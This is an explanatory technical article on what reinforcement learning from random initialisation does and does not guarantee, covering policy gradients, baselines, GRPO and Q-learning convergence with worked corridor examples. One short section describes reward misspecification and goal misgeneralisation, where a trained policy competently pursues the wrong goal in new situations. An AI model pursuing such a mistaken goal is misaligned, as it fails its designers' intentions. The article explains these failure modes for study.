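# What reinforcement training from random initial behaviour does and does not guarantee

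## What is being trained and what a guarantee would say

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training often starts from an agent that acts at random. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game players and walking robots, and companies use it to adjust language models.

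The idea comes from animal psychology. In 1898 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal tends to repeat a response that had a satisfying effect in the same situation, and to drop one that brought discomfort. Psychologists now call this the law of effect.

The statement that an agent "learns to get reward" can be read in several ways. Some readings are theorems that hold under certain conditions, others have very small counterexamples, and one concerns something the mathematics does not describe. Telling them apart requires being precise about what training changes and what stays fixed.

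### A corridor with a coin

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of N cells, numbered 1 to N from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that if it tries to move left from cell 1, it stays there. Reaching a coin in cell N earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Every other step earns 0.

The state is the situation the agent is in, which here is its cell. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the corridor, the policy consists of N − 1 numbers, the probability of going right in each cell except the last. Training changes only those numbers, not the corridor, the coin or the scoring.

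The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes right reaches the coin on its (N − 1)th step. If the first step carries no discount, the agent's return is γ to the power N − 2, or 0.43 for ten cells and γ = 0.9.

Researchers call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that bears on the future: in cell 4 it makes no difference how the agent got there. In symbols, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as

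M = (S, A, P, γ, r)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) the reward for that action. In the corridor P(5 | 4, right) = 1, and r is 0 everywhere except for going right in cell N − 1. The policy is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The objective is the expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

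where E is the average over the starting state, the random choices of the policy and any randomness in the environment. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. Chi and colleagues note that at least one policy is best from every state at once, and that it need not randomise. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have an expected return above 1/(1 − γ). That quantity, the discount horizon, is also roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still count. For γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and a coin 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003.

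In this formalism, the policy π(a | s) takes a state as its input, not the reward. The reward appears only in J and is used only by the algorithm that adjusts the policy.

The formalism also assumes that the agent observes the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows a door. The agent could see the same view from many places, each requiring a different action. A policy that uses only the current view can therefore do worse than one that also uses memory. Many of the theorems do not cover such cases.

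With three cells, J is short enough to write down. Suppose the policy goes right with the same probability p in cells 1 and 2. Then

J = γp² / (1 − (1 − p)γ − p(1 − p)γ²).

For γ = 0.9, a policy that picks left and right evenly has J = 0.65. Raising p to 0.9 gives 0.87, and going right every time gives 0.90, the maximum. Now set γ to 1. The formula gives exactly 1 for every p above zero, so an agent that dithers for a thousand steps scores as well as one that walks straight to the coin. Murphy makes the same point with a similar row of cells: without discounting, the optimal values give no guidance about which way to step, since either way the agent can still reach the goal. So "optimal" here means "goes straight to the coin" only because the designers chose a γ below 1. (A limit on the number of steps would also do it.)

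The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the Q-value minus the average Q-value under the policy in that state. In the three-cell corridor, under the even policy with γ = 0.9, going right in cell 2 has a Q-value of 1. Going left has a Q-value of 0.58, because the agent returns to cell 1 and still has to reach the coin. The average is 0.79, so the advantages are +0.21 and −0.21. In cell 1, one step further from the coin, they are only about +0.06 and −0.06. The update rule uses differences like these, which shrink with distance from the reward.

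### Two meanings of a random start

In the theory, a random start usually means a uniform policy, which gives each of K actions probability 1/K in every state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a theorem that assumes this start, for a single repeated choice among K actions. The proof shows that under exact updates the best action's probability never falls below its initial 1/K, and the speed of learning follows from that lower bound. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) also starts its analysis from a uniform policy.

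A uniform start is easy to arrange in a table, which stores a separate number for every state and action. In the corridor example, every entry is set to 1/2. Few practical problems fit in a table, so engineers represent the policy with a neural network, whose parameters (weights) are shared across all states. They draw the initial weights at random, which is the second meaning of a random start. Random weights don't necessarily give every action the same probability.

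A typical network outputs one score, or logit, per action, and a softmax policy makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Equal scores give equal probabilities. A gap of 1 between two scores gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. The gaps between the initial scores therefore determine whether the untrained agent's actions are meaningfully random.

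Engineers make the initial action probabilities nearly even by starting the last layer with small weights. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents this practice in the reference code for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The hidden layers start at a scale of about 1.4, and the layer that produces the policy starts at 0.01. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents to move five simulated bodies, varying over fifty design choices. They recommend making the last layer's initial weights 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes. This change alone raised performance on the humanoid body by 66%.

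Those tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results on four of the five bodies when initial actions clustered fairly tightly around zero, rather than being spread as evenly as possible. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) supports the view that the distribution of initial actions is what matters. Two different schemes for drawing the weights happened to give similar initial actions, and learning then went almost identically in every environment.

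An untrained network can give its outputs nearly equal probabilities and still favour the same one on most inputs. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) ran photographs of dogs and cats through untrained image classifiers. With one common design, a given random draw of weights most often put either all or none of the pictures in the "dog" class. With another, the split was most often half and half. The random draws favoured neither class on average, but an individual network could strongly favour one. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), one output scores highest on most inputs if the outputs' average scores are far apart compared with how much each score varies across inputs.

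These are classifiers, but the result should also apply to a policy network with a few discrete actions, which likewise outputs one score per option. Shrinking the last layer does not remove the initial preference, because multiplying all the scores by 0.01 brings the probabilities close together but keeps their order. An untrained network for the corridor might go left with probability 0.501 in every cell, whereas a uniform table has no such preference.

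The lean also shows in movement. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied untrained networks that steer a point through space, with no noise added to the choice of action. Nearby states produce similar outputs, so the point keeps moving in roughly its initial direction. After t steps its distance from a straight line is at most ½δLₐLπt², where δ is the longest possible step, Lₐ measures how strongly the next state depends on the action, and Lπ measures how quickly the network's output changes from place to place. The path is therefore nearly straight when t is small. When Adamczyk put up a barrier with a narrow opening, these paths often missed it. Drawing a fresh network at every step gave a wandering path that got through eventually, but slowly. Random weights therefore need not produce a random walk, though the effect should be weaker in a policy that samples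 its actions, because sampling adds noise.

Some training does not start at random in either sense. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider systems that learn from large amounts of data before they go through reinforcement learning, so the starting policy already has a great deal of structure.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who states that training makes an agent get reward may mean any of these:

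1. Expected return rises as training goes on.
2. Learning settles down, so that the policy stops changing.
3. It settles on a policy that is optimal for the given reward function.
4. The trained policy does what its designers wanted, including in situations that training did not contain.

Each needs its own premises.

The policy improvement theorem, which Murphy proves in a few lines, is the cleanest result on raising expected return. If we compute the exact value of every state under any policy, then switch in each state to the action those values favour, the new policy is at least as good from every state. In the three-cell corridor, going right has the positive advantage in both cells, so one such step takes the even policy from 0.65 to 0.90. The theorem requires exact values. An agent that has seen a handful of episodes has only estimates, and a run of luck can make the worse action look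 better, in which case the next update lowers J. Even a steady rise can level off early. If J goes from 0.65 to 0.70 to 0.725, and each later gain is half the last, it never gets past 0.75.

Whether learning settles depends partly on the method. According to Murphy, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest, may diverge once an approximation replaces the table. Even when learning settles, it may settle on the worst possible policy. A corridor agent that goes left with probability 1 in cell 1 never sees the coin, so every return is 0 and an update driven by reward alone leaves the policy unchanged.

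A proof that training settles on an optimal policy has to rule out such dead ends. Policy iteration, which repeats the improvement step above, avoids them. The ten-cell corridor has 2⁹ = 512 policies that do not randomise, and each round finds a strictly better one until none exists, so the procedure must stop. Murphy shows that the policy on which it stops is optimal. This argument assumes that P and r are known, but an agent that learns by trial and error knows neither. It has to try the actions that matter often enough to find out, and in a long corridor random play may take very long to reach the coin even once. Many theorems therefore establish convergence "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, which puts no bound on the time it takes.

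The claim about designers differs in kind, because nothing in (S, A, P, γ, r) represents what they had in mind. It requires a connection between the reward function and their wishes, but not an optimal policy. If they only want the coin fetched fairly promptly, the corridor policy with J = 0.87 is good enough. Murphy discusses the "reward hypothesis" that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward, and remarks that its truth depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, someone still has to find a suitable reward function and write it down. Designers who want the coin quickly but set γ to 1 have already made a small mistake, since their objective ranks the agent that dithers equal to the one that walks straight to the coin.

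Ngo and colleagues distinguish two failures. A reward function is misspecified if the rewards it assigns do not match its designers' actual preferences. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even with a correct reward function, when the policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This could happen in the corridor, because "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end. Correcting the reward function would not help, because training never included situations where the two goals lead to different rewards.

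A policy can also be incompetent in situations it wasn't trained on, which Ngo and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If the policy is a table for a corridor of N cells, it has no entry for cell N + 1. A network would still produce action probabilities for that cell, but the optimality theorem for the N-cell corridor does not cover them.

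## How a reward changes the probability of an action

After each action, the agent observes the reward for that action but not the rewards other actions would have produced. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, a method for improving a policy from this partial information. Policy-gradient algorithms still build on it.

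The derivation is shortest for a single choice among K actions, with no states and no later consequences. (Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine.) If action a earns r(a) on average, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a) r(a)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. Since r(a) does not depend on θ,

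∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a).

The agent cannot compute this sum, because it would need the reward of every action. But the chain rule gives ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r ∇log π(a)].

The sum is now an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. The agent can draw one action, observe the reward and multiply it by ∇log π(a), which depends only on the policy. The product is a noisy estimate of ∇J that is correct on average. Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which has nothing to do with the scores inside a softmax policy. The REINFORCE update is

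Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size and b is a baseline, which we can set to zero for now. The reward's only role in this rule is to scale the change.

For a softmax policy the derivative is simple. As *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) works out, log π(a) changes at rate 1 − π(a) with the score of action a, and at rate −π(a′) with the score of any other action a′. So if the agent draws a and earns r, the score of a changes by αr(1 − π(a)), and the score of each other action changes by −αrπ(a′). Averaging over all the draws gives

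expected change in the score of a = α π(a) [r(a) − J].

When there is only one choice to make, r(a) − J is the action's advantage, so the expected change in the action's score is its probability times its advantage times the step size. For several states, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the same formula with one more factor, which measures how often the policy visits the state, with later visits discounted.

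### One exact step and one sampled step

Suppose three actions have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, the policy is uniform and the step size is 1. The expected reward is 0.633, so the advantages are +0.367, +0.267 and −0.633. Multiplying each by 1/3 gives score changes of +0.122, +0.089 and −0.211. The probabilities become about 0.373, 0.360 and 0.267, and the expected reward rises to 0.697.

The step makes the second action more likely, even though it is not the best, because its reward is above the policy's current average. Its advantage becomes negative only when that average passes 0.9.

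That calculation used all three rewards, but an agent that learns by trial and error draws one action and uses only the reward it gets. This table shows what one update without a baseline does in each case.

| | Action 1 (reward 1) | Action 2 (reward 0.9) | Action 3 (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| Exact step | 0.373 | 0.360 | 0.267 | 0.697 |
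| Agent draws action 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.767 |
| Agent draws action 2 | 0.224 | 0.552 | 0.224 | 0.721 |
| Agent draws action 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.633 |

If the agent draws the second action, the probability of the best action drops from 0.333 to 0.224. The probability of the worst action drops by the same amount, because the update has no information that distinguishes the two. But the three possible score changes for the best action are +0.667, −0.3 and 0, and their average is +0.122, the same as in the exact step.

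Even an exact step can make the best action less likely if the policy is uneven. Suppose the best, second-best and worst actions have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The second-best action has a smaller advantage than the best one, but it is six times as probable, so its score rises by 0.156 while the best action's score rises by only 0.036. The step lowers the best action's probability from 0.1 to 0.098, even though it raises the expected reward from 0.64 to 0.70.

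### Baselines

Adding 1 to every reward makes them 2, 1.9 and 1, but doesn't change the advantages or the exact step. But a sampled step can be much worse. If the agent draws the worst action and earns 1, that action's probability rises to 0.576, and the policy's expected reward, measured by the original rewards, falls from 0.633 to 0.403.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes this dependence on where the designers put zero. It also leaves the average update unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the action drawn. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, give the reason in one line:

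Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) b = b ∇Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A common choice for the baseline b is the policy's average reward, so that r − b estimates the advantage. In the example with the original rewards, b = 0.633 cuts the variance of the update to about a fifth. Drawing the second action now lowers the best action's probability only to 0.303. Drawing the third action, which changed nothing before, now lowers its own probability to 0.210.

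For decades researchers justified baselines mainly by this reduction in noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline can also affect which action the policy settles on. They used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a policy that initially gave the best action a probability of only about 0.6%. They compared the baseline that minimises variance with one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines give equally noisy updates, but all fifteen runs with the higher one reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one quickly settled on the second-best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best action.

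The sign of r − b explains the difference. With a low baseline almost any reward counts as good news, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which produces more of the same data. With a high baseline most draws make the action less likely, and the agent keeps trying others. Chung and colleagues call the first pattern committal. A baseline of 0.95 in the worked example shows the second: whichever action the agent draws, the best action becomes more likely. (Of course, choosing 0.95 requires knowing the rewards in advance.)

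These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides the change in the drawn action's score by that action's probability, so its steps can be far more aggressive than plain REINFORCE's. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that, for this variant, the average-reward baseline makes updates less aggressive, and that this may matter more than the lower variance.

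### Credit over several steps

The probability of a whole path through an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum have zero gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters θ, so the agent needs no model of its environment. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the same argument covers language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action.

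The remaining expression is the return multiplied by the sum of ∇log π over all the steps, so every action in the episode gets the same credit. Suppose that in the three-cell corridor the agent bumps into the left wall once and then goes right twice. With γ = 0.9 its return is 0.81, and REINFORCE multiplies all three steps by 0.81, including the mistaken one. If the policy chooses left and right with equal probability, the contributions from the left and right steps in cell 1 cancel exactly. The updates favour going right only over many episodes, because episodes with fewer detours have higher returns. Williams reported that this version was especially slow and attributed this to the uniform spreading of credit.

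One improvement is to credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so including them adds noise to the update without changing its average. This does not help in the corridor, where the only reward comes at the end.

A learned estimate of state values helps more. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the current policy. After each step, the agent can compare what it expected with what it now expects:

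r + γV(s′) − V(s).

With exact values, the one-step comparison gives the advantages already worked out for this corridor: −0.06 for the step into the wall, +0.06 for the first step right and +0.21 for the last. A single episode is now enough to identify the left step as a mistake. Researchers call the component that estimates the values a critic. Errors in its estimates cause errors in the credit each action receives. Generalized advantage estimation, a common compromise, combines the one-step comparison with longer stretches of observed reward, which reduces the effect of the critic's errors but adds noise.

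GRPO is a method for training language models without a critic. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is about +1.7 and the others' is about −0.6. In the usual version, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains a useless detour, training therefore reinforces the detour too, as in the corridor.

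### What the update guarantees

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update has a positive component along the gradient of expected reward wherever that gradient is nonzero. If all parameters share one step size, the average update equals the gradient multiplied by that step size. He proved the same for episodes. He also stated that there was not yet a general theory of where the algorithm ends up.

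A direction that is right on average does not make every step an improvement. Chung and colleagues quote a standard bound from optimisation theory for the expected change over one step:

E[J after] − J before ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) Var(g)

where g is the sampled gradient estimate and L limits how quickly the true gradient can change. The first term is the gain from moving uphill and the second is the cost of noise. The gain shrinks in proportion to α, but the cost shrinks with α², so a small enough step raises J on average. How small depends on where the policy is. Near a flat spot ‖∇J‖ is close to zero while the noise may persist, and a step size that worked earlier can start to do harm.

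With a constant step size, a noisy run generally ends up moving around within a region where the gradient is small. The classic remedy is to shrink the step sizes so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The policy can then still move any distance, while the accumulated noise stays bounded. *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* illustrates this remedy on a one-dimensional problem.

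Zhang and colleagues recover convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, under standard conditions. Rewards must be bounded, ∇log π must be bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and the gradient estimates must be correct on average. In tasks without a natural end, cutting every episode off at a fixed length biases the estimates, so Zhang and colleagues stop each episode at a random time.

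A stationary point may not be good. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) points out that it can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, where J rises in some directions and falls in others. Murphy's statement that policy-gradient methods converge to a local optimum therefore needs qualifying. According to Zhang and colleagues, the older theory supports it only for runs that start near a local optimum. Their modified algorithm occasionally takes a larger step to escape saddle points, but its proof assumes, among other things, that rewards always have the same sign.

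None of this guarantees a global optimum. Such a guarantee needs more specific assumptions. For example, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves almost-sure convergence to the best action for a single repeated choice in which no two actions have the same average reward.

### The updates that practitioners use

In the exact gradient of the discounted return, the discount factor γ discounts later rewards inside each Q-value, and γᵗ multiplies the contribution of the step at time t. Most implementations leave out γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omitted it, and that only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

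Omitting the factor γᵗ is harmless in the three-cell corridor. Under the even policy with a step size of 1, the exact gradient raises the score for going right by 0.093 in cell 1 and 0.135 in cell 2. Without γᵗ, the increases are 0.129 and 0.209. Cell 2 gets relatively more weight, but both changes still have the correct sign.

The shortened update need not be the gradient of any function, though. Nota and Thomas prove this with an example equivalent to a corridor in which a wrong move ends the episode and two correct moves earn a reward of 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the correct moves, each with its own parameter, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their derivatives with respect to those parameters. The update is then γp₁′p₂ for the first parameter and p₁p₂′ for the second. If these were the partial derivatives of one smooth function, differentiating the first by the second parameter would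 give the same result as differentiating the second by the first. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

The paper's other example is more damaging. Two decisions share one parameter, so the policy chooses action A with the same probability at both. At the first decision, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 and then earns 100, while B earns 2 and then loses 100. Always choosing A gives the highest total reward. It is also best under the true objective with γ = 0, which counts only the first reward. But the shortened update gives the second decision full weight and counts only its immediate reward, which favours B twice as strongly as the first decision favours A. Exact updates therefore push the policy towards always choosing B, the worst policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted return. The parameter falls without limit as the probability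 of A approaches zero.

Setting γ to 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. The result applies to the plain update averaged over whole episodes, and may not hold for algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms. It also doesn't show that failure is common. Methods that omit the factor work well in many applications, though why is an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what practitioners care about.

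GRPO departs from the derivation in a different way. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, when answers are marked right or wrong, its expected update on one question points along the true gradient but is scaled by a factor that depends on the current success rate. The proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers and that the policy has barely changed since it produced them. When training covers many questions, this scaling changes the objective. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), plain REINFORCE maximises the average of t, the probability of answering a question correctly, whereas GRPO maximises something close to the average of arcsin(√t). The slope of that function is about five times as large at t = 0.01 or t = 0.99 as at t = 0.5, so GRPO puts more weight on questions that the model almost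 always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

Sampling error can matter as much as the formula. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured it in PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated walking bodies. Implementations at the time typically estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. Such estimates agreed poorly with a reference computed from ten million pairs, and were sometimes uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with it, yet the agents kept improving. On one task, the critic's values were off by about 50% and reduced the noise only modestly, but agents trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward. The committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues describe might explain part of that gap, though neither study tested this.

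Ilyas and colleagues also examined the surrogate objective, a stand-in for expected return that these algorithms maximise at each update. Early in training, the surrogate roughly matched the true reward. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward, and for PPO this persisted even with far more data.

Training with PPO still sometimes makes the policy worse. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO with 30 random seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks and used 500 starting states to estimate the true return of policies produced during training. They measured how far the latest policy's return was below the best so far, as a fraction of the gap between that best return and the run's average. The median drop ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking task.

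Since the last policy may not be the best one, practitioners have to choose which to keep. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared keeping the last policy, picking the one with the best recent training episodes, and picking the one with the best separate test episodes. The last policy was usually decent, but picking by separate tests gave a better one in 66% of untied comparisons when the drop was below 0.25, and in all of them when it was above 0.75. These tests added roughly 20% to the resources needed for training. Picking by training episodes gave results much closer to those from keeping the last policy, perhaps because those episodes also supply the data for the updates.

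## Learning values: convergence for tables, divergence with approximation

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, whereas Q-learning adjusts estimates of the Q-values, which in the simplest case sit in a table. After taking action a in state s, earning r and arriving in s′, the agent changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is again a step size. The bracket is called the target, and it combines one observed reward with the table's own estimate of later rewards. Using the table's own estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

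In the three-cell corridor, suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every table entry starts at 0. On the agent's first walk straight to the coin, the step from cell 1 changes nothing, because the entries for cell 2 are still 0. The step from cell 2 raises its entry to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from cell 1 has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its entry rises to 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the coin, one cell at a time. The correct final entries are 1 for going right in cell 2, 0.9 for going right in cell 1, and 0.81 for going left in either cell, since the agent can still walk to the coin after a wasted step.

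### The theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities and average rewards never change.
- The agent observes the state and stores every Q-value in a separate table entry.
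- Rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1, or else every possible way of acting eventually ends the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to something finite.

Watkins and Dayan consider the condition on visits the most important. They acknowledge that it may look strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The visits don't have to come from one continuous run, so designers can move the agent to a different state between steps.

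Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each step of experience goes on a card, with the newest card on top of the deck. To play action a in state s, the player deals from the top until a card for that state and action turns up. With probability equal to that card's step size, the player collects the recorded reward and moves to the recorded next state. Otherwise the player keeps dealing. The initial table entries are at the bottom of the deck. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current table holds exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, and the chance of reaching the bottom within any fixed number of moves goes to zero.

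*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) replaced the card game with a more general argument. Tsitsiklis also pointed out that the 1992 proof implicitly fixes in advance which entry is updated at each step, so it does not cover an agent whose experience influences what it tries next. His proof covers such an agent, and it requires rewards only to have finite variance, whereas the 1992 proof required them to be bounded.

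### Why the table settles

Suppose for a moment that the agent could compute every target exactly, averaging over all possible next states. Take two tables that differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima over actions also differ by at most d, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ narrows it to γd. Chi and colleagues write this property, called contraction, as

‖T(Q₁) − T(Q₂)‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

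where T replaces every entry with its exact target and the double bars stand for the largest entry in absolute value. The optimal table is the only one that T leaves unchanged. Each full sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.01 within 66 sweeps.

Real targets are noisy because the agent sees only one next state at a time, but suitable step sizes average out the noise. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do this, and they reduce the weight of an entry's initial value to 1/(n + 1) after n updates. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. Their sum is finite, and the weight of the initial value never falls below one half, so half of the initial error would remain even if every target were correct. The condition on the squares of the steps limits the noise, as it does for policy gradients.

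Tsitsiklis combines the two ideas. Suppose all errors eventually stay below some bound. Once every entry has had enough further updates, the noise has averaged out and the errors stay below a smaller bound, and the argument repeats. The argument can fail if the agent stops updating even one entry, because that entry's error stays the same and may affect the targets of entries that lead to it.

### What does not affect the limit

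The argument does not depend on the initial table. Optimistic, pessimistic and random entries all lead to the same limit, although the choice can affect how long convergence takes.

This independence relies on discounting, or on episodes that must end. The corridor with γ = 1 has neither, since an agent can bump into the left wall forever. If every entry in the three-cell table starts at 5, the entry for going right in cell 2 soon drops towards its true value of 1. But going left in cell 2 has a target equal to the best entry for cell 1, which is 5, and both entries for cell 1 also have targets of 5. These three false values already match their targets, so they never change, and an agent that always picks the highest-valued action turns back from the coin every time. Tsitsiklis gives a condition for undiscounted problems that rules this out, which is that any policy that might never finish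 must have an infinite expected cost from some starting state. A penalty of 0.01 per step would satisfy it.

The theorem guarantees that the values in the table converge, but the agent need not act on them, and its behaviour may never improve. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, note that choosing actions uniformly at random is enough for Q-learning to converge. If an agent goes left or right at random forever in the three-cell corridor, the values in its table will converge to 1, 0.9 and 0.81, while its own expected return stays at 0.65. A policy that took the best action in the table for each cell would have an expected return of 0.90.

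Always choosing the action with the highest value in the table is riskier. An agent that starts from a table of zeros and breaks ties by going left never leaves cell 1. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that purely greedy learning had still produced the best backgammon program of its day, among other successes. The dice may have provided the variety that greedy choices lack.

### SARSA and exploration that fades

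SARSA differs from Q-learning only in its target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next rather than the action with the highest table value in s′. SARSA is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including the mistakes it makes while exploring. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about one policy while following another.

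The difference can change which action looks best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which has a bad action that the agent might take while exploring. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the move towards that state is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, so it does better to avoid that state.

For SARSA to reach the optimal values, exploration therefore has to fade without ever stopping. Singh and colleagues require that the agent try each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and that its choices become greedy in the limit. One rule that works is to act at random with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the random choices never end. But a realistic run would include only a few of them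 in each state. With c = 0.5, the agent makes about seven in its first million visits to the state.

According to Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, the early proofs for Q-learning use step sizes that depend on a separate count of visits to each state-action pair, which practitioners rarely keep. Later proofs dropped the counts but required fixed behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove convergence without either restriction, for an agent that mostly favours actions with high estimates and keeps a constant minimum of random choice.

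### How much data it takes

The best known general bound comes from Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*. To bring every entry within ε of its optimal value with high probability, Q-learning needs on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound assumes a simulator that supplies one fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. Li and colleagues obtain the same fourth power of the discount horizon when the data come from a single run, but then the agent also has to reach every pair by its own efforts, which can take far longer.

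For the ten-cell corridor, which has 18 pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 give 18 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies that by 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and a corridor without randomness needs far fewer samples. But Li and colleagues also construct a problem with four states and two actions on which the number of samples Q-learning needs does grow as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan need only the third power, and no method can do better in general.

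The extra factor comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is +0.5 on average. The target passes this overestimate on to earlier states.

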